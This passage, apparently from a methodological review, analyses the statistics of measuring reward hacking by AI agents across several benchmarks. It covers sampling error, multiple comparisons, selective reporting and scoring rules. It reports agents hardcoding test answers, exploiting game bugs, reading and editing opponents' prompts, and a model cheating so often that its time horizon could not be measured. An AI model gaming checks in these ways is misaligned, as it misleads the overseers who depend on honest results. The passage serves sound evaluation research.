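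Long runs make the weights harder to control because each weight is a product of probability ratios, one for every token the model wrote. If the two models' probabilities differed by 1% in the same direction on each of 1,000 tokens, the weight would change by a factor of about 21,000 (own arithmetic). Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outside researchers can't use it on most leading agents.

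### Extrapolating to the most gameable task

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small samples of queries to predict the worst case in a much larger set. For each sampled query, they measured the probability that the model would show a given behaviour, such as providing instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then put these probabilities on a transformed scale, fitted a straight line through the ten highest, and extended it.

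On this scale, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. With tasks in place of queries, if the worst task in ten had a gaming rate of 1% and the worst in 100 had 5%, the forecast would be about 14% for the worst in 1,000 and 28% for the worst in 10,000 (own arithmetic).

In the main test, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful text among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the rest must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. In another test, they measured the probabilities by sampling complete answers from Claude 3.5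 Haiku, and the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Jones and colleagues also forecast whether models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, but they did not test agents in long tasks.

For gaming, this approach would estimate something other than the average rate, and it might not be cheap. Measuring 100 tasks with 100 rollouts each would take 10,000 rollouts, which would cost $50,000 to $500,000 at Thaman's prices. At least ten tasks would also need measurable gaming rates. The forecast also assumes that later tasks come from the same source as the tested ones, so it could miss a new kind of loophole.

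The whole field is young, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as "still in its infancy".

### Subsampling a large set of robot runs

A team that already has many runs can check how much the results of a smaller study would have varied. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 50 times on each of 54 variants of simulated robot tasks. They repeatedly drew smaller sets from these 2,700 runs and recalculated the overall score, which ranges from 0 to 100.

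The full set of 50 runs per variant gave a score of 34.59. In 10,000 draws of six runs per variant, the middle 95% of scores ranged from 30.65 to 38.51. The first six runs the team recorded for each variant gave 36.55. Because no draw used the same run twice, the range shrinks to zero at 50 runs per variant, even though a new set of 50 would give a somewhat different score. For six new runs per variant, the range would be about 7% wider (own arithmetic).

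The study measured task scores, so its range does not apply directly to gaming rates. The procedure does apply, and so does the warning that results can still vary substantially across more than 300 runs of the same tasks. Estimates of a rare gaming rate would vary much more relative to the rate itself. If 27 of the 2,700 runs had contained gaming (a rate of 1%), the middle 95% of draws with six runs per variant would have given rates from zero to 2.2% (own arithmetic).

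### Cheaper tests that measure a different rate

Sequential tests, splitting and importance sampling are all meant to measure the agent's original gaming rate. Running easier tasks also costs less, but it changes what is measured. In Thaman's chains of small tasks, the average gaming rate at five steps was 2.3%, compared with 8.1% for the full tasks. The small tasks may be useful for early experiments, but a team could not convert one rate into the other without knowing how the ratio varies between agents.

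Changing the prompt can have a much larger effect. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. This is an extreme case, but it shows why the gaming rate under a prompt that makes gaming common enough to count may give no indication of the rate under the normal prompt.

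Researchers can concentrate runs on tasks with known loopholes and still estimate the rate for the whole benchmark if they weight the results correctly. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's tasks have a known loophole, and that the agent games those tasks 10% of the time and never games the others. Multiplying the rate observed in 300 runs on the loophole tasks by 0.1 estimates the overall rate of 1% as precisely as 3,300 runs spread across the benchmark. But this assumes that the agent never games the other tasks. If 100 runs on those tasks found no gaming, the upper limit on their gaming rate would be 3.0%, which could add up to 2.7 percentage points to the overall rate (own arithmetic).

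## How much of the published variation in gaming rates is sampling error?

Sampling error explains very little of the difference between models in some published results but could explain most of it in others. Prasad and colleagues tested seven agents on BAITBENCH and found gaming rates from 20.8% to 76.1%, a far wider range than chance would produce with 180 runs per agent. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, twelve models exploited bugs in text games at rates from 8% to 50%. With about 25 attempts per model, chance could have produced most of that spread.

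No meta-analysis appears to have pooled gaming rates across benchmarks, so there is no single figure for the share of variation due to sampling error across the whole literature. Such a figure would also be hard to interpret because it would depend on which models the researchers chose. Very different models will show large real differences even with few runs, while the variation among similar models may be mostly noise.

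### Comparing the observed spread with chance

The method starts by turning each published rate back into a count. For example, 2.1% of 145 problems is three problems. The next step is to suppose that all the models share one gaming rate q, and that each has n independent runs. Chance alone would then give their observed rates a variance of q(1 − q)/n. If the models' true rates also differ, the variance of those true rates is added to this, so

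Share due to chance = [q(1 − q)/n] / observed variance of the rates

The table applies this formula to four benchmarks (own arithmetic). One of them, *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gives separate rates for four exploits: reading a hidden solution, using a bug in the game's code, reading an opponent's prompt, and editing text that the opponent will see. Another, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with the test files used to check their solutions. In nine problems, which the paper calls ambiguous, the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement.

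| Results | Models | Runs per model | Range of rates (%) | Observed SD (points) | SD expected by chance (points) | Share of variance due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, all tasks | 7 | 180 | 20.8–76.1 | 18.2 | 3.7 | 4% |
| Thaman, standard tasks | 13 | 275 | 0–13.9 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 7% |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hidden solution | 12 | 55 | 0–56.3 | 16.7 | 4.5 | 7% |
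| *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, reading prompts | 12 | 35 | 0–60.0 | 19.8 | 6.4 | 11% |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, editing prompts | 12 | 35 | 0–31.4 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 13% |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, code bugs | 12 | 25 | 8–50 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 85% |
| Gabor and colleagues, unambiguous problems | 3 | 145 | 0.7–2.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | All |
| Gabor and colleagues, ambiguous problems | 3 | 9 | 22.2–44.4 | 11.1 | 15.7 | All |

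These shares are rough. With twelve models, the observed variance is uncertain by about 40%, and with three agents it is barely informative. The number of runs per model also varies slightly within some rows. The calculation treats every run as independent, although all the models in each study attempted the same tasks. If some tasks are much easier to game than others, results from repeating the study on the same tasks would vary less than the table suggests.

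The shares can be used to adjust individual results. If chance accounts for a share B of the variance, a better estimate of a model's true rate is

Adjusted rate = average + (1 − B) × (observed rate − average)

The highest rate in a noisy table is usually too high, since a model is more likely to come first if chance raised its measured rate. Qwen3.6-plus exploited code bugs in 50% of its attempts, compared with an average of about 35%. With B at 85%, its rate moves 85% of the way to that average, giving an adjusted rate of 37%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate of 13.9% in Thaman's benchmark falls only slightly, to about 13.2% (own arithmetic).

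### Differences too large for chance

Prasad and colleagues ran each agent 60 times on each of three task families. The usual formula gives a standard error of three to four percentage points for an agent's overall rate. It tends to overstate the error here, because every agent did the same number of runs in each family. Claude Opus 4.6 gamed nearly every task in two of the families and about 31% in the third. If the study were repeated with the same three families, the standard error of that model's overall rate would be about two points (own arithmetic).

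The ranking is also partly consistent across the three families. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in all three, according to both of the paper's judges. If the agents all had the same true rate, the same one would come first in all three about one time in 49 (own arithmetic). Neighbouring agents are harder to rank. Gemini 3 Flash had an overall rate of 65.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.2%, a gap smaller than either agent's standard error.

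Much of the spread comes from Kimi K2.5, whose rate was 20.8%. Many of its runs contained no logged experiments, and its rate was 46.8% among runs with at least one. If all seven agents are compared only on such runs, their rates range from 46.8% to 76.5%, and chance accounts for about 12% of the variance instead of 4% (own arithmetic). Most of the variation is still real, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is about half as large.

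Real variation between agents may come from their scaffolds as well as their models. Prasad and colleagues conclude that scaffolds do not explain the differences between models, because the gaming rate did not change significantly for either of the two models they moved to a shared scaffold. They matched 112 pairs of runs for GPT-5.4 and 97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With each combination of task, data size and prompt weighted equally, GPT-5.4's rate rose by 4.7 points (interval −3.8 to 13.2) and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 4.2 points (interval −11.4 to 3.3).

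Those intervals rule out very large effects, but both changes narrowed the gap between the models. In the matched runs, the gap was 20 points on the models' own scaffolds and nine points on the shared one. The weighted estimates suggest that the shared scaffold narrowed the gap by 8.9 points, with an interval from about −2 to 20 (own arithmetic, treating the two estimates as independent), so the scaffolds could account for anywhere from none to all of the gap between these two models.

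The average gaming rate also fell as the amount of data in a task grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Each figure comes from about 420 runs, so chance can't explain the drop. The same agents would have had a much higher overall rate on a version of the benchmark with only small datasets.

### Small counts and outliers

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* ran each model five times on each game, with three consecutive games per run. For the prompt-editing exploit, the published rates above zero are 2.9%, 5.7% and 31.4%, which match one, two and eleven runs out of 35. But the appendix lists eight two-player games for this exploit, which would make 40 runs per model, so a single gaming run would give a rate of 2.5%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps one game is missing from the results.

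On this reading, seven of the twelve models never edited an opponent's prompt, three did so once, GLM-5.1 did so twice, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so eleven times. Without Gemini, there were five gaming runs among 385. If the remaining eleven models all had the same true rate, at least one of them would have two or more of the five gaming runs about 65% of the time, so GLM-5.1's rate is not evidence that it differs from the other ten. The results for all eleven are consistent with a common rate of about 1.3% (own arithmetic).

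Gemini's results do not fit a single rate shared by all twelve models. If the models did share one and the runs were independent, the chance that any model would have at least 11 of the 16 gaming runs, as Gemini did, is about one in 100 million. But runs of the same game may not be independent. With five runs per game, Gemini's 11 gaming runs must have come from at least three games. If they came from exactly three, counting games instead of runs gives three of seven for Gemini against at most five of 77 for the other models combined. Fisher's test then gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is weak evidence because Gemini was picked out as the highest of twelve models (own arithmetic). The result is therefore strong evidence that Gemini's rate is higher on these games, but it may be much weaker evidence about new ones.

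Other results make a real difference more plausible. The file that agents could edit was in the same directory as the opponent's prompt. GLM-5.1 read the prompt in 60% of its runs but edited the other file in only 5.7%. Kimi K2.5 read the prompt about as often as Gemini but edited the other file only once. Finding the directory therefore wasn't enough to make most models edit the file.

If a team drops the most extreme model after seeing the results, a test of the remaining models will find too few differences, because the team chose which model to drop by its rate. A fairer test simulates many sets of twelve models with equal rates, drops the model with the highest observed rate from each set, and compares the remaining spread with the spread among the eleven models left in the real data. The team should also report the result with all the models included, because Gemini is one of the models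 that the benchmark set out to compare and nothing suggests that its result was a recording error.

The rates for code bugs are consistent with one common rate for all twelve models without any such adjustment (chi-square test, p ≈ 0.3). If every model had the same rate, the highest and lowest results would still differ by about 32 percentage points on average; the observed difference was 42 points. But *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that some bugs were much easier to exploit than others, and all the models faced the same five games. If half of the variance lies between games, the spread expected by chance is smaller and the p-value falls below 0.01 (own arithmetic). Publishing a count for each game would show which calculation is right.

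Gabor and colleagues' results on ambiguous problems are based on even smaller counts. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers in four of nine problems, Anthropic's Claude Code in three, and Google's Gemini CLI in two. Each problem changes an agent's rate by 11 percentage points. If Codex and Gemini CLI had the same true rate, a difference of at least two problems would still occur about 60% of the time (own arithmetic).

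A sample of nine can still show a large effect. Codex gamed four of the nine ambiguous problems but only one of the 145 others. If gaming were unrelated to ambiguity, at least four of Codex's five cases would fall among those nine in fewer than one in 30,000 studies (own arithmetic). The results support the claim that faulty tests encourage gaming, but they can't be used to rank the agents.

Researchers sometimes look for causes of differences that chance could explain. Gabor and colleagues compare their gaming rate for GPT-5 on unambiguous problems, 0.7% (one attempt in 145), with 2.3% (18 in 789) in an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Gabor and colleagues suggest that METR's more complex tasks may explain the difference. If the true rates were equal, the smaller study would have at most one of the 19 attempts about 18% of the time (own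 arithmetic). Task complexity may well matter, but these two rates are poor evidence that it does.

### Rates that do not match the described samples

In Thaman's results, the estimated sampling error depends heavily on what counts as an observation. The upper limit of 1.3% for the two models with no gaming is consistent with about 275 observations, with every step and chain counted separately. Counting only the 40 task instances would raise the limit to 8.8%. It would also raise the share of the variance between models that chance could explain from 7% to about half (own arithmetic).

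The number of independent observations is probably between 40 and 275, since steps from the same instance share data but require different work. The main difference would still be significant at the 5% level with only 40 observations per model. The published rates would then correspond to about six gaming observations for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and none for DeepSeek-V3, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 on Fisher's test (own arithmetic).

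Thaman describes a clean separation between tiers of models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are near zero, a group with rates below 1% has upper limits of at most 2.6%, and the models from o1 upwards have lower limits of at least 4.2%. These tiers omit Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.6%. With 275 observations, their intervals are about 2% to 7% and 2.5% to 8% (own arithmetic). Both intervals overlap with both neighbouring tiers. There is strong evidence that the highest rates differ from the lowest, but not that the models fall into separate groups.

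The order within the highest group is also uncertain, as Thaman acknowledges for small differences. The paper nevertheless describes OpenAI's rates as a steady gradient from GPT-4o through o1, o3-mini and o4-mini to o3. GPT-4o clearly has a lower rate than the others, but the rates of the four reasoning models, which range from 6.8% to 11.8%, are consistent with a single shared rate (p-value about 0.14, own arithmetic). The paper doesn't separately measure how much reinforcement learning each model received, so the gradient only ranks the models by gaming rate.

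Some of the smaller rates cannot come from the sample the paper describes. In each task family, each model had ten instances of six steps each, plus roughly nine chains, for a total of about 69 observations. One gaming observation in 69 would be a rate of about 1.4%, but the published rates for DeepSeek-V3 in the four families are 0.4%, 0.8%, 0.7% and 0.5%. A rate that rounds to 0.4% requires at least 222 observations in that family. Four rates above zero also require at least four gaming observations, but the model's overall interval of 0.1% to 2.6% matches two gaming observations in 275 (own arithmetic).

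The family rates are also more regular than independent samples of this size should be. All seven models with overall rates above 3% gamed data pipelines least, followed in increasing order by file reconstruction, log analysis and performance optimisation. Even if each model had a one-in-four chance of showing that exact order, which is generous given how close many of the rates are, all seven would show it in only about one in 16,000 studies (own arithmetic). Using the same task instances for every model would make this pattern less surprising, but it would not explain rates below 1.4%.

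The average has a similar problem. Thaman's 6.5% for the ordinary test environment is an average over all models and tasks, but the 13 models' rates in the main test average 4.6%. Including the hard versions of the tasks, which average 9.2%, could raise the overall average to 6.5%, but Thaman does not report including them (own arithmetic).

The paper does not explain any of these discrepancies. Thaman may have used more runs than the paper describes, weighted them, or smoothed the family rates with a statistical model. Thaman promises to release the logs and analysis scripts, which should show the counts behind each rate. Until then, the broad differences between models are more reliable than the family rates or anything calculated from them.

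### Different settings for different models

The formula for the share due to chance attributes all remaining variation to the models, but some of it may come from their sampling settings. Thaman used a temperature of 0.7 for most models but the provider's default sampling for o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini, which are four of the five models with the highest rates. So in most comparisons between reasoning models and others, the sampling settings differed too. The settings can't explain the gap between the two DeepSeek models, which both ran at 0.7.

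Gabor and colleagues also tested ten models on a shared scaffold, but with different reasoning settings. Most of OpenAI's reasoning models ran at high effort, but GPT-5.5 ran at medium. Claude Opus 4.7 also ran at medium effort, while Anthropic's earlier reasoning models had a budget of 32,000 thinking tokens. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming at high effort than at low, so a drop in the newest models' rates could be partly due to their settings. More runs at the same settings would not show how much of the drop came from the settings and how much from the models themselves.

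### Multiple comparisons

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* has four sets of rates for twelve models. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so testing every pair in one set at the 5% level would produce about three significant differences on average even if none of the models really differed (own arithmetic). A reader who searches the table for striking differences will therefore probably find some that are due to chance.

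One protection is to test first whether the whole set of rates varies more than chance would predict, and to compare pairs only if it does. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Bonferroni and Holm both keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

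In BAITBENCH, half of the runs had a prompt that told agents not to rely on leaks, duplicates or other shortcuts. Across all seven agents, the prompt reduced gaming by 6.2 points (p = 0.001). GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points (p < 0.001) and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 8.9 points (p = 0.011). Prasad and colleagues treat both as reductions. Under Holm's correction for seven comparisons, GPT-5.4's p-value is below its threshold of 0.0071, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's is above its threshold of 0.0083 (own arithmetic). The evidence that the prompt changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's behaviour is therefore only suggestive.

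The average effect can also misrepresent a typical agent. GPT-5.4 contributes more than half of the total reduction, and the other six agents' rates fell by an average of 3.2 points. One of those six, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had a rate increase of 8.3 points, though this may be chance (p = 0.099). But the seven effects vary far more than expected from their standard errors if the prompt affected every agent equally (own arithmetic).

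In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, some prompts pressure the model by promising rewards or threatening to replace it. Claude and Gemini gamed less under greater pressure, which the paper calls counterintuitive. Each model had 30 runs at each of three pressure levels, so for a gaming rate near 30%, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. If pressure had no effect, there would still be about a one in five chance that at least two of the five models would game less at each higher level (own arithmetic). The finding is worth testing again before anyone tries to explain it.

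### Selective reporting

Published rates can also be too high or too low because researchers choose which results to report. Suppose a team tries five versions of a prompt, runs the agent 20 times on each, and publishes the result for only one. If the true gaming rate is 10% for all five, the highest observed rate will average about 18% and the lowest about 3% (own arithmetic). A researcher who wants a vivid example of gaming and a company that wants to show its agent is safe could publish very different rates from the same data.

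The choice of tasks has a similar effect. In their early experiments, Prasad and colleagues saw no gaming when agents trained small language models, even after the researchers added pressure and set unrealistic targets. On another benchmark, agents cheated in none of four runs under the original rules and in four of five runs after the researchers removed four rules against cheating. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.048 (own arithmetic), but the runs also differed in their time limits and in the models the agents were training. The researchers concluded that very open-ended tasks made cheating less likely, so they built smaller ones for the main study. This choice is sensible and openly described, but it means that the 57.1% average applies to tasks chosen partly because agents were likely to game them.

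Gabor and colleagues' ambiguous problems have a more direct selection effect. GPT-5 identified seven of the nine, and the researchers added the other two while reviewing runs by hand. They mainly reviewed runs that a detector had flagged, so they were more likely to reclassify a problem as ambiguous if an agent had gamed it. This would raise the gaming rate on ambiguous problems and lower it on the others. Codex gamed four of the nine ambiguous problems (44%). Its rate on the original seven was two in seven (29%) if it gamed both of the added problems, or four in seven (57%) if it gamed neither (own arithmetic).

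Looking for trends in subgroups creates another opportunity for selection. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in gaming over time across all their models, but they report a decline among the four Anthropic reasoning models they tested. Even if the rate fell with every release, that order would occur by chance one time in 24, and they could have found a similar trend in another company's models or on the other type of problem.

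A single subgroup's result can also be misleading when the overall result is not. When Prasad and colleagues asked agents to assess the validity of each experiment, Kimi K2.5's gaming rate rose from five of 17 runs to 12 of 17, with a p-value of about 0.04 (own arithmetic). The rate did not rise for any of the other three agents tested, but a researcher who reported only Kimi's results could have claimed that reflection makes models cheat. Part of Kimi's increase probably came from attempting more of the tasks, since it had logged no experiments in many of its original runs.

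Most benchmark papers give readers little help in judging such differences. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from articles at six major conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that researchers rarely performed statistical tests. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Citations of this figure often mention only statistical tests, as in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

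That review predates the four gaming benchmarks discussed here, and it may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Prasad and colleagues report intervals and tests for their main results, as does Thaman. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* shows standard errors in its charts but gives none in its table of twelve models. Gabor and colleagues warn that their results on nine problems are noisy but give no intervals for their main rates.

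### When the counting rule matters more than chance

Gabor and colleagues distinguish gaming from heuristic solutions, which pass some tests without solving the problem in general. One such program searched for the answer when the input was small and always returned zero when it was large. Whether the study found a difference between the agents depends on whether heuristic solutions count as gaming. If they don't, Claude Code gamed three of the 145 unambiguous problems and Codex gamed one, a difference that chance easily explains. Counting them raises the totals to 33 and two, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation (own arithmetic).

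METR (2026) ran into a larger version of this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's tests use more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its usual scaffold.

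METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules as a failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Under that rule, GPT-5.6's estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that leaving them out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

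The estimates differ by a factor of at least 24 even though they come from the same attempts. The time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, because they show where the model's success rate falls to 50%. If the model cheats on many of those tasks, counting the cheating attempts as successes can leave no clear point where it starts to fail. The estimate then extends far beyond a day, the length of the longest tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts removes much of the evidence about long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

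The three scoring rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure estimates how long a task the model can complete without cheating, but it treats tasks the model could have solved honestly as ones it couldn't solve. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing score. Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on similar attempts where it didn't cheat, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is struggling. More runs would narrow the interval around each estimate but would not make the three estimates converge.
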